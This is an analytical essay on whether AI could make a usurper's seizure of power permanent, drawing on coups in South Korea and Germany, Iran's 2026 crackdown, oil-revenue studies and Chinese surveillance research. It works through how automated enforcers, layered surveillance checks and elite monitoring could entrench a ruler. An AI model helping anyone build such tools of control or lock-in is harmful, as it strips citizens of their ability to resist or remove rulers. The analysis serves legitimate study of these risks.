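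The historical record might also stop being a guide if AI can do the work of a regime's supporters. *AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought paper, divides past rebellions into those that a state's essential supporters launched or allowed, and those that could have succeeded even against their determined opposition. It argues that automating the supporters' work would rule out the first kind, and that a powerful enough regime could defeat the second. Romania clearly belongs to the first kind, and the changes of power in Greece and Argentina depended on officers in much the same way. Every regime in these data sets needed people to run it, so the data can't show how often a ruler who didn't need them would fall.

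They are more useful for the years before a ruler reaches that point. Suppose a usurper took ten years to replace his soldiers, police and essential workers, and faced the 13% annual risk of a typical military regime throughout. He would have about a one in four chance of still being in power at the end. At the 2% annual risk of a monarchy, his chance would be about four in five.

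## Could a ruler do without human enforcers and workers?

A usurper has to keep the cooperation of his soldiers, police and essential workers until he finishes replacing them. If he never finishes, he has to keep it for as long as he rules. The argument that his seizure of power would be irreversible therefore depends on whether AI could do all of their work, including keeping the AI itself running.

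### Why orders need willing people

When a ruler orders an opponent's arrest, a police chief has to assign officers, a clerk has to find the address, the officers have to go to the door, and a judge and a jailer have to cooperate. Any of them can refuse. More often they stall, lose the file or warn the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order needs ten people and each independently has a 5% chance of failing to carry it out. The order then succeeds about 60% of the time. If machines that always obey take over seven of the ten jobs, it succeeds about 86% of the time.

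In a crisis, though, people's decisions depend on what they expect others to do. A soldier who refuses alone to fire on a crowd may be shot, but if his whole company refuses, he may end up a hero. As Davidson retells Singh's argument in the AXRP interview, a government that most officers dislike can still be secure if each officer expects the others to arrest anyone who moves against it. That expectation is correct because the others reason the same way. Once everyone believes that a new ruler has won, the same reasoning protects him, which is Singh's explanation of why plotters rush to the radio station.

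An officer's own opinions may have little effect on which side he backs. Suppose he loses ten points for ending up on the losing side and gains one for backing the side he prefers. He will then back the side he dislikes if he thinks its chance of winning is above 55%. If he had no preference, the threshold would be 50%.

A minority of an army can beat the majority because officers who oppose a coup can't safely ask one another about it. Davidson agrees that a third of the army could not defeat the other two thirds if those two thirds knew they were on the same side. One tactic in Singh's book is to call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup. Each commander waits for somebody else to object, and when nobody does, they all go along with it.

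An army robot built to obey one person would do so whether or not he seemed to be winning. Human soldiers nearby would know this, so even a small force of these robots might convince them that he would win.

Depending on people puts a ruler at a disadvantage even when nobody rebels. The generals who are best at winning wars are also best placed to stage a coup, so dictators often promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky discusses this trade-off in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), an essay based on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. AI appears to let autocrats escape the trade-off, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

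### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree banned political activity and put the press under army control. The constitution allowed the Assembly to cancel martial law by a majority of its 300 members, so to keep it in force Yoon had to stop at least 150 of them from voting.

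Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police officers in the operation. Special forces were to fly to the Assembly by helicopter, but they were delayed around forty minutes because an officer at the Capital Defence Command would not let them enter restricted airspace when nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Police blocked the gates, and legislators, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fences. When soldiers broke in through the windows, parliamentary staff held them back with piles of furniture and fire extinguishers.

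The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Yoon denied it. The commander did not pass the order on, and his armed soldiers did not shoot anyone. Counter-intelligence officers on their way to the election commission reportedly passed the time eating noodles at a convenience store. At about one in the morning, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon gave way before dawn.

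The Assembly impeached him eleven days later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police acted half-heartedly.

Very few people openly mutinied against Yoon. A colonel asked for a reason, a general did not pass on an order, and some officers were slow to finish supper. Each delay was small, but the operation had to succeed within about two and a half hours. Robots loyal to Yoon would not have delayed in these ways, and the nearly 300 soldiers who entered the grounds would probably have been enough to stop the vote if they had tried harder.

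### Iran, January 2026

The protests in Iran began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. They spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters began demanding an end to the Islamic Republic. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the protests the largest since the 1979 revolution, with millions in the streets. After an earlier uprising, the state had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. The cameras did not stop women from breaking the code or crowds from gathering.

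The regime survived by killing people on a scale that Iran had not seen in earlier protests. Security forces fired live ammunition into crowds, mostly on 8 and 9 January, after the authorities had cut off the internet. Foreign Shia militias helped them. No large unit is known to have changed sides.

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of ten. The Iranian government put the number at 3,117, including members of its own security forces. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Two health ministry officials told *Time* magazine that as many as 30,000 people might have died in the two worst days, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the total may have exceeded that. The estimates differ partly because HRANA counted only cases it could verify during a communications blackout, so its number is probably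 too low, while the highest estimates rely on anonymous officials or partial hospital records.

Iran's rulers had spent decades preparing for such a day. The Revolutionary Guards, who are separate from the regular army, recruit for political loyalty and own a large part of the economy, so their officers would lose a great deal if the regime fell. Militiamen from abroad have no relatives in the crowd. Career pressure can also make people obey. The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R.* describes research by Glässel and Scharpf on the Nazi squads that shot Jews in Eastern Europe. Many recruits had blemished records or little police experience, and zealous killing helped their careers. In 1937, the Soviet secret police deliberately recruited people with little education and made its offices compete over arrests.

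Rulers can sometimes get obedience without machines if they have spent long enough choosing and rewarding the right people. Yoon had not done this. His soldiers served a democracy and had grown up hearing about Gwangju, where an earlier martial-law army massacred civilians in 1980. Automation would add little to the obedience Iran's rulers already had, but it would give a usurper in an established democracy obedience he could hardly get any other way.

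### How many loyal units would be enough

A usurper doesn't need to automate a whole army to take power. Some past plotters needed only a few battalions, and Yoon's plan would have needed even fewer men.

Holding a country is much harder. On 4 December one of South Korea's two main union federations called a general strike until Yoon left office, and large crowds were gathering. The United States Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a usual minimum against an armed rebellion. For South Korea that would be about a million, roughly twice the number in its armed forces. Most dictatorships manage with far fewer because most people comply most of the time, so the figure is better read as what a usurper might need if compliance broke down everywhere.

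The cost of such a robot force could fall quickly. Forethought's report on coups cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Running a million robots around the clock for a year would cost about $158 billion at the higher price, more than three times South Korea's defence budget, and less than $9 billion at the lower one. But when the report came out in 2025, no robot could do the job of a soldier or police officer.

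Seizing power may therefore require much less automation than holding it. There could be enough machines to capture a parliament many years before there were enough to police every town. Until then, the usurper would have to rely on ordinary soldiers believing that he had won, as past plotters did.

### What machines would have to take over

Armies have automated target-finding more than other tasks. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, an opinion piece from June 2026, reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to select sites to bomb in Iran. This speeds up staff officers' work but doesn't replace a soldier facing a crowd. Ukraine has gone further on the battlefield, where drones do much of the killing and ground robots have helped to take enemy positions. People still steer most of those machines, and its army has struggled for years to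 recruit enough infantry. Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons but requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Companies, like soldiers, can refuse to help a government. Anthropic would not remove the safeguards that barred the Pentagon from using its products for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the government to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Even so, one supplier's refusal, like one soldier's, can't stop a government unless others refuse too. But a week after the order, the armed forces were still using Claude, which suggests that a government can't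 change suppliers immediately.

Police forces have automated surveillance much more than arrests. In the 2026 Spanish edition of *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Chinese officers increasingly work in command centres, looking at screens of data that AI has already filtered. Officers used to direct street units based on this information, but language models are taking over that coordination. Weber expects robots to move from supporting human officers to detaining dissidents themselves.

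Even surveillance still takes people. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) observed that although a dictator doesn't have to pay software to read people's messages, he does have to pay people to check what it finds. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a system acting without human checks makes mistakes on a national scale, while checking creates a queue and takes away much of the speed that made AI attractive. Iran's rulers, like many others, also still use neighbours and colleagues as informants, according to Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026).

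Civil administration looks easier to automate, because much of it consists of reading and writing documents. Gunitsky cites Russia's digital development minister, who said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, who announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are intentions, and politicians often announce more than they deliver. But the attraction for a ruler is clear. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and that such presenters need no salary and can't be arrested. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

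Machines also need people to build, repair and update them, and Gunitsky sees this as the main flaw in the project. He and Schneier call these people digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne. Their work is too technical for a ruler to judge. They could delay an alert by a few hours, degrade a camera feed or change the list of people the system marks as threats. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin learned what was happening from his security services. Gunitsky imagines a later ruler who gets such warnings through software whose engineers have already made a deal with a rebel.

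Russia's government seems to understand how much it needs IT specialists. When they began leaving the country in 2022, it gave them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and gave their employers tax breaks. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to keep all its engineers because it doesn't know in advance which few it will need.

Most autocracies couldn't build the most advanced AI systems even with willing engineers. For example, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. A foreign supplier has no local faction to join, which makes a palace coup less likely, but its own government can order it to withdraw the service. The hardware has an even longer supply chain. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and even Ukraine, which built a drone industry during wartime, has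 relied on Chinese motors and batteries. A usurper in the United States or China would control more of this chain than anyone else, though neither country controlled all of it in 2026.

### The last mile

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, October 2026), Jie Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, argues that autocrats will gain less from AI than people expect. He grants that AI gives them unprecedented powers of surveillance, but somebody still has to coerce the people the system finds, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

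Better detection can increase the work of enforcement. Suppose that new cameras increase the number of offenders a regime identifies each year from 1,000 to 100,000, and that each arrest takes 20 hours of police work. The regime then needs about 1,100 full-time officers for arrests instead of 11, not counting judges and jailers. It can ignore most cases, but people may notice that most offenders go unpunished and stop being afraid.

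January's events in Iran and the night in Seoul both fit Lian's argument. Iran's cameras could identify protesters, but only armed men could clear the streets, and the regime survived because they were willing to shoot. In Seoul, Yoon knew exactly where the legislators were but lacked people who would drag them out.

One reply is that a regime may need to use force much less often once people know it can find them. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old girl in southern Russia who was sentenced in June 2026 to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. A pensioner in Astrakhan, whom police identified from camera footage, got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Neither case required riot police,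 and a few such punishments can frighten many people. But officers and judges still had to impose them, and this kind of deterrence did not work in Iran once millions of people took to the streets together.

A regime could also use AI to watch its enforcers. Software that tracked vehicles and reported every stop would have made it harder for the officers in Seoul to eat noodles. But officials may resist being monitored. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Beijing may not have cared enough to overrule them, though a ruler who feared for his life probably would. Still, China is where one would expect this kind of monitoring to succeed, and the system seems to have been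 rolled back because it was accurate.

The most important reply is that Lian's objection assumes human henchmen. If robots could make arrests, guard prisons and disperse crowds, the last mile would no longer give anyone a chance to refuse. Lian's argument is therefore strong against a regime that adds AI surveillance to a human police force, which describes every regime in October 2026, but much weaker against one that has also automated the use of force. It is also uncertain whether such machines would keep obeying the ruler over many years, which would affect the regime's internal stability.

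### Strikes and refusal to cooperate

A ruler with a perfectly obedient army can still fail if nobody will work for him. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, seized Berlin with the help of a marine brigade. The German army would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But the government had called for a general strike, and millions of workers took part. Berlin lost its gas, water, electricity and trams. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay him money without a valid signature, and he gave up after four days.

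Kapp's soldiers stayed loyal to him, so replacing them with robots would not have saved him. He needed clerks, bankers and power-station workers to cooperate. An automated army could have forced some of them back to work, but a ruler who does this still has to find people who know the jobs, and they can do them badly even under guard.

More recently, strikes called by branches of Tunisia's national labour federation helped drive out President Ben Ali in January 2011. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that replacing human labour with AI would weaken this kind of resistance by concentrating wealth and leaving civil society with fewer means to oppose a regime.

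The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that throughout history, the owners of capital have needed workers, and rulers have needed large populations to produce wealth and fight wars. Human-level AI combined with capable robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, which they accepted partly because they needed skilled workers. They would also have no reason to support an income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and admits that AI progress might slow down and have effects more like those of earlier machines.

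His claim about incentives is plausible but too strong in one respect. A ruler who no longer needs people's work may still want to pay them to keep them quiet, and in a very rich automated economy even generous payments might cost him little. People could then live comfortably and still be unable to remove him, since he could stop the payments at any time and they would have no work to withhold.

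### Would AI revenue act like oil?

Oil already gives some governments an income that depends on very few of their citizens. Political scientists call the resulting loss of accountability the political resource curse. A government funded by taxes has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing to pay, while one funded by oil can ignore them or buy them off. Forethought's report suggests that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, and that citizens would be less able to resist a coup or the gradual dismantling of democracy.

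The evidence on oil gives this idea moderate support. Benjamin Smith's 2004 study of developing countries between 1960 and 1999 found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer, and that greater repression did not explain this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the wider theory in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that a country did not generally become less democratic as its oil income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

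In a 2015 study, Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that oil helps autocratic regimes mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, and saw little sign that it made democratisation less likely. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which may have discouraged coups. This protection is still useful to a usurper, since rivals within the elite are the most likely to overthrow him.

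Oil wealth has also failed to protect rulers who relied on oil workers. In the autumn of 1978, about 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from around six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah left the country the following January. He had a large army and one of the world's biggest oil incomes, but those workers could cut off most of that income. An AI industry might give even fewer people that power, because data centres need relatively few staff once they are running. They would be the engineers whom Gunitsky describes, and perhaps the electricians who keep the power on.

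In other ways, AI income may be less dependable than oil income. An oilfield can't leave the country, but a company can train or run its models abroad. If competitors can copy the best systems cheaply, prices and profits will fall, leaving less to tax. AI companies also need customers. If most households had lost their wages, the companies' revenue would have to come from other businesses, foreigners or the state itself.

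AI could be worse for citizens than oil in one respect. Oil gives a ruler money but doesn't replace workers, so a Saudi king still needs teachers, doctors and soldiers, some of them foreign. Sufficiently capable AI would give a ruler both money and labour.

No large country was close to this in 2026. The United States government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits. A usurper in Washington would therefore have needed tens of millions of people to keep going to work. Established democracies may also handle sudden wealth better than young or weak ones. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it has stayed democratic.

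### The premise now and under full automation

In October 2026 no ruler could have done without human enforcers and workers. Automation had gone furthest in surveillance and in choosing military targets, but soldiers and police still did nearly all the physical coercion, and governments still relied largely on taxes paid by workers. Anyone who seized power using that year's AI would have been vulnerable to many of the same refusals that defeated Kapp and Yoon.

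Partial automation would still help a ruler, since he would need the cooperation of fewer people and could choose them more carefully. It is less clear that he would be safer, because ten thousand carefully chosen men are easier to pay and watch than a million conscripts but can also conspire more easily. He might have two teams of engineers check each other's work, as dictators have long kept rival security forces, but he would still have to trust at least one team to be honest with him.

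It is mostly true that a ruler with full automation could do without human enforcers and workers. If machines fought, policed, administered, grew the food, generated the power and repaired one another, soldiers could not mutiny and workers could not usefully strike. This is almost true by definition, so the uncertainty is whether any ruler would get that far. AI might never fully replace the engineers, and one country might never control the whole supply chain. Gunitsky thinks people will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him the systems would soon run themselves.

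The order in which AI takes over these jobs could matter as much as whether it eventually takes over all of them. A usurper who had automated his soldiers but not his power stations would, like Kapp, still depend on workers who could strike. But he would have a better army than Kapp's, and he could use it to force people to work while he built machines to replace them.

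## Could surveillance stop opposition before it forms?

A ruler who still depends on workers, such as those in power stations, is vulnerable to strikes. The argument that a first seizure of power would be final assumes that AI could detect planned strikes, protests and plots early enough for him to prevent them. China has come closer to this than almost any other state. Its surveillance seems to have made unrest less frequent, but crowds in several cities still gathered in 2022 to criticise the national leadership.

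### Four tasks that "total surveillance" combines

People who talk about total surveillance usually mean several tasks at once, and AI is much better at some of them than at others.

The easiest surveillance task is identifying someone the state already knows about, by matching a face or a phone to a record on file. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone on the Moscow metro, and the police traced him through its cameras. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. By 2022, the metro's facial recognition system, Sfera, had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026).

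Finding opponents whom the state doesn't yet know is harder. The state has to infer the opinions of millions of people from what they write, buy and visit, and the people it most needs to find are trying to look ordinary. Predicting who will act is harder still, since most people who dislike their government never do. Acting on those predictions still required human police officers in 2026.

Police can sometimes seem to predict opposition when they are only using a list of past protesters. Many Muscovites who had joined earlier protests said that police arrested them just before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. The police already had their names and could find them by their faces, so they didn't have to work out what these people were thinking.

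In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the state has interned Uyghurs on a huge scale, a police platform collects people's medical records, electricity use, movements and messages. Sania and colleagues report that it gathers this data with advanced computer vision but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. Some of the warning signs are arbitrary, such as a change of facial expression. Mass repression there did not require accurate prediction, because the state was willing to detain people who had done nothing.

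### Why catching a few people early can be enough

Suppose ten people are thinking of protesting. The first will go alone, the second will go if one person is already there, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up protesting. If the police arrest only the second person, the first protests alone and the other eight stay home.

The economist Timur Kuran used examples of this kind to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Nobody can see how many others must be protesting before each person will join, and a small change in one person's threshold can decide whether one person protests or ten do. For the same reason, a state that could identify that person would not have to frighten everyone else.

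Xu (2020) applies similar reasoning to a dictator's budget in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* The dictator faces radicals, who are likely to start a protest, and moderates, who might join one. If he can't tell them apart, his cheapest option is to keep the moderates content with schools, pensions and other benefits that everybody receives. If surveillance shows him who the radicals are, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Surveillance therefore hurts even people who would never have protested.

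Xu limits this theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on income from oil or similar sources. A usurper's dictatorship would not be stable in its first months, and if AI companies' profits paid for his government, he might have less reason to cut benefits. The theory's claim that arresting a few organisers costs less than buying off a whole population is the part most likely to apply to him.

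### Fear hides discontent from the ruler too

Kuran used the term "preference falsification" to describe people expressing opinions they think are safe instead of the ones they hold. This protects them from the police, but it also deprives the ruler of an accurate picture of the country, and he learns less from what people say as their fear of him grows.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. On 31 August 1989 its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it wasn't, because their job was to prevent one. The Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later. In a survey the following year, 76% of East Germans said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

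The Stasi knew a great deal about individual East Germans but misjudged how quickly they would act together. Better information might not have saved the regime, though, which fell partly because the Soviet Union would not send troops to rescue it.

Xu thinks digital surveillance largely solves this problem, because people now leave so many records of what they do. Anastasopoulos and Lian think it only hides the problem. In their view, frightened people give evasive data to the models, and local officials distort the data further by suppressing bad news or exaggerating threats to look vigilant. The ruler then puts too much trust in precise-looking numbers. Much depends on which records the state collects, because people can disguise what they say more easily than they can disguise, for years, whom they meet, where they go and what they spend.

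The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this in an experiment on Chinese censorship data. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, he reports that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people revealed what they really thought. More data did not easily fix the problem, though material from the free world helped. Deciding which posts to delete is a different task from finding conspirators, so the result supports Anastasopoulos and Lian only indirectly.

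It also suggests that a tyranny covering the whole world would have worse data than one with free neighbours. But someone who seized power in an established democracy would start with unusually good data, because he would inherit years of messages, donations and party registrations from people who had no reason to hide their politics. These records would go out of date as people changed their minds and children grew up. They would be most accurate in his first years, when he would also be easiest to remove.

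### What surveillance has achieved in China

Xu tested his theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance network that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. It links databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him.

About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 completed it later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the two groups' counties, and found that those in the early group went on to spend 11.6% more than the others. A second method, which allowed for the possibility that counties with more repression installed the system sooner, gave 3.6%. He treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

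To study the second phase, which added street cameras, he used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Arrests of activists rose where cameras were installed. He also found that, across the two phases, local governments provided fewer public goods.

These results show that the police used the system, but they are weaker evidence that it found the right people. Arrests would rise whether surveillance revealed more real radicals or produced more false alarms.

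In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition AI. Police buy more of this AI after unrest, so comparing places with more and less of it would make the technology look ineffective. The researchers instead used the weather, which police do not control. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, some weather conditions make local unrest more likely. They tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

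An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in both cut it by half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. The lack of a detectable effect from these other bodies' AI makes it less likely that the police results arose only because well-run places buy more technology and have fewer protests.

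Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The purchases also improved the technology. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest were releasing 48.6% more software products within two years, and their chance of starting to export tripled. This is a modest real-world example of a self-entrenching regime, since protests led to purchases that made later protests easier to suppress.

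Beraja and colleagues warn that their results do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI. The effect they found, a quarter or a half, is also far from total, and most of the events they counted were local disputes that were unlikely to bring down a government.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a growing number of protests as surveillance has expanded. Surveillance can still prevent some protests while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution cause more, and the rising count may also partly reflect better monitoring. Even so, the increase makes it hard to argue that surveillance in China stops opposition before it forms.

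### China in 2022

During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave residents a health code on their phones. A green code let people travel and enter public places, and a red one could confine them to their homes. Some people received red codes by mistake and could not find out why or appeal.

In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. City inspectors later found that officials there had turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which restricted their movement. The codes were well suited to stopping a known group of people, but depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou that July, and the protest ended in violence.

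In October 2022 a protester hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking the lockdowns and calling Xi Jinping a dictator. The next month a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city under a long lockdown, and crowds gathered in several cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for censors to search for. Some people in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government lifted most of its pandemic restrictions. Police then traced some of the protesters through phone data and facial recognition, and detained them.

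Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern threshold whiplash. The state tightens its controls, provokes anger, suddenly loosens the controls, and then tries to repair the damage. The surveillance system was good at finding individuals but struggled with a movement that had no central organisers to arrest in advance. In the example of the ten protesters, shared anger had made all of them willing, at the same time, to join with fewer others, so arresting one or two would not have stopped the protest.

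The protests, however, did not come close to removing Xi, and the police could still identify people afterwards. They may only have hastened a policy change that was coming anyway, because the restrictions were already straining the economy and local governments.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off, the score above which it flags somebody. Lowering the cut-off catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that better AI cannot remove it because real opponents are so rare.

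In their main example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means it correctly labels 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It would catch about ten threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. At the same rates, a scan of China's 1.4 billion people would wrongly flag about 14 million. A stricter cut-off might flag one innocent person in a thousand but catch only half the threats. In the million-person scan, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people and catch five threats.

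The police can then investigate everyone, which takes enormous effort and angers innocent people, or ignore most alerts and waste the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

That is true of a single check, but a state with more processing power can run more checks. Before any check, the odds that a given person is a threat are about 1 to 100,000. A flag from a 99% accurate system multiplies those odds by 99, because the system is 99 times as likely to flag someone who is a threat as someone who isn't. A second flag multiplies them by 99 again if the two checks' errors are independent.

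| Check | People examined | Innocents still flagged | Threats still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Second | about 10,000 | about 100 | 9.8 |
| Third | about 110 | about 1 | 9.7 |

After three independent checks, roughly ten of the eleven people still under suspicion would be real threats. The rarity of opponents therefore would not by itself prevent surveillance from identifying them, and the later checks require few resources because they cover so few people.

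In practice, the errors would not be independent. A student writing a thesis on protest movements might read banned books, meet activists and send them money, so her browsing, movements and bank account would all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. If one in twenty of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged were like her, about 500 innocent people would still be flagged after every further check, or 50 for each real threat. Using copies of one AI model for the checks would make this worse, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

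Real opponents also adapt. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and opponents elsewhere leave their phones at home or write in code. Anastasopoulos and Lian relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once somebody uses it as a target. Adaptation especially weakens a series of checks, because an opponent who passes any one of them goes free. If evasion reduced each check's chance of catching a real threat from 99% to 50%, three checks would leave only one or two of the ten under suspicion. The ruler could arrest everybody who failed any single check, but then he would again be arresting tens of thousands of innocent people.

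The dilemma therefore remains, though in a weaker form than Anastasopoulos and Lian present. Repeated checks would work well against opponents who were careless or didn't know what the state was looking for, but badly against a few disciplined people who knew. AI might also learn to recognize new disguises faster than people could invent them, and someone who always left her phone at home might stand out by doing so.

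### Cheap investigators and harmless anger

Human analysts are the bottleneck in the example. If each of the 10,000 people flagged needed 20 hours of investigation, the work would take more than 100 officers a full year for every million residents. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain. If AI could do an investigator's work on that hardware, investigating everyone flagged would cost $2 million, or $2 per resident, and real threats would no longer be missed because alerts went unread.

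Innocent people would still resent the investigations. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard this resentment as one of the main drawbacks of false alarms, and in 2022 it did hurt China's government, because crowds could still gather and the state still needed people to work and obey. But anger threatens a ruler only if people can act on it. Uyghurs in Xinjiang had every reason to resent their treatment but could not stop it. They are a small minority in a country whose police and army are mostly Han Chinese. A ruler with automated enforcers might have as little to fear from the whole population as China's government has from the Uyghurs.

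People may also not know enough about the surveillance to be angry. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian states largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship from the public, and use propaganda to make them seem normal. Someone denied a passport or a promotion may never learn that a risk score was the reason.

Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance frightens citizens, who expect a better-informed government to repress them more, but can also give them an opportunity to coordinate opposition. That opportunity depends on access to public information, which a ruler who controlled the media could restrict.

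### A thousand insiders

The calibration dilemma is weakest for insiders, who are the greatest threat to dictators. In Svolik's count, insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who were forced out, and the public only about a fifth. If surveillance halved the danger from the public and changed nothing else, a dictator's risk of forced removal would fall by only about a tenth.

There are few insiders, and the ruler already knows their names. Suppose he watches 1,000 generals, ministers and engineers with the same 99% accuracy, and ten of them are plotting. He would flag about ten plotters and ten innocent people, so about half of his suspects would be guilty. A second independent check would clear nearly all the innocent people.

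Mistakes about this group are more dangerous for the ruler, though. If he arrests a loyal general, the other generals may decide to act before he suspects them too. Insiders also know how the state watches people, and some of them may run the system that does it. Yet AI surveillance of a small elite would not produce the huge number of false alarms that makes scanning a whole population so difficult, and it could protect a dictator from the people who have most often overthrown dictators. That would probably help a usurper more than any improvement in watching the public.

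### What a dominant regime would need to see

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which a regime assigns one loyal AI per person to watch them all the time. At $10 an hour, this would cost about $88,000 a year for each person, roughly US GDP per person. They note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade of such declines would cut the cost to between about $300 and $15,000 a year. They also expect AI to make society much richer, so constant individual surveillance could eventually take up a small share of its output.

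They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go that far. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival force strong enough to threaten it, and from settling parts of space outside its reach. It probably wouldn't need to control ideas, since people who hated it couldn't harm it as long as its AI systems stayed loyal. It could let them complain and perhaps vote on some things.

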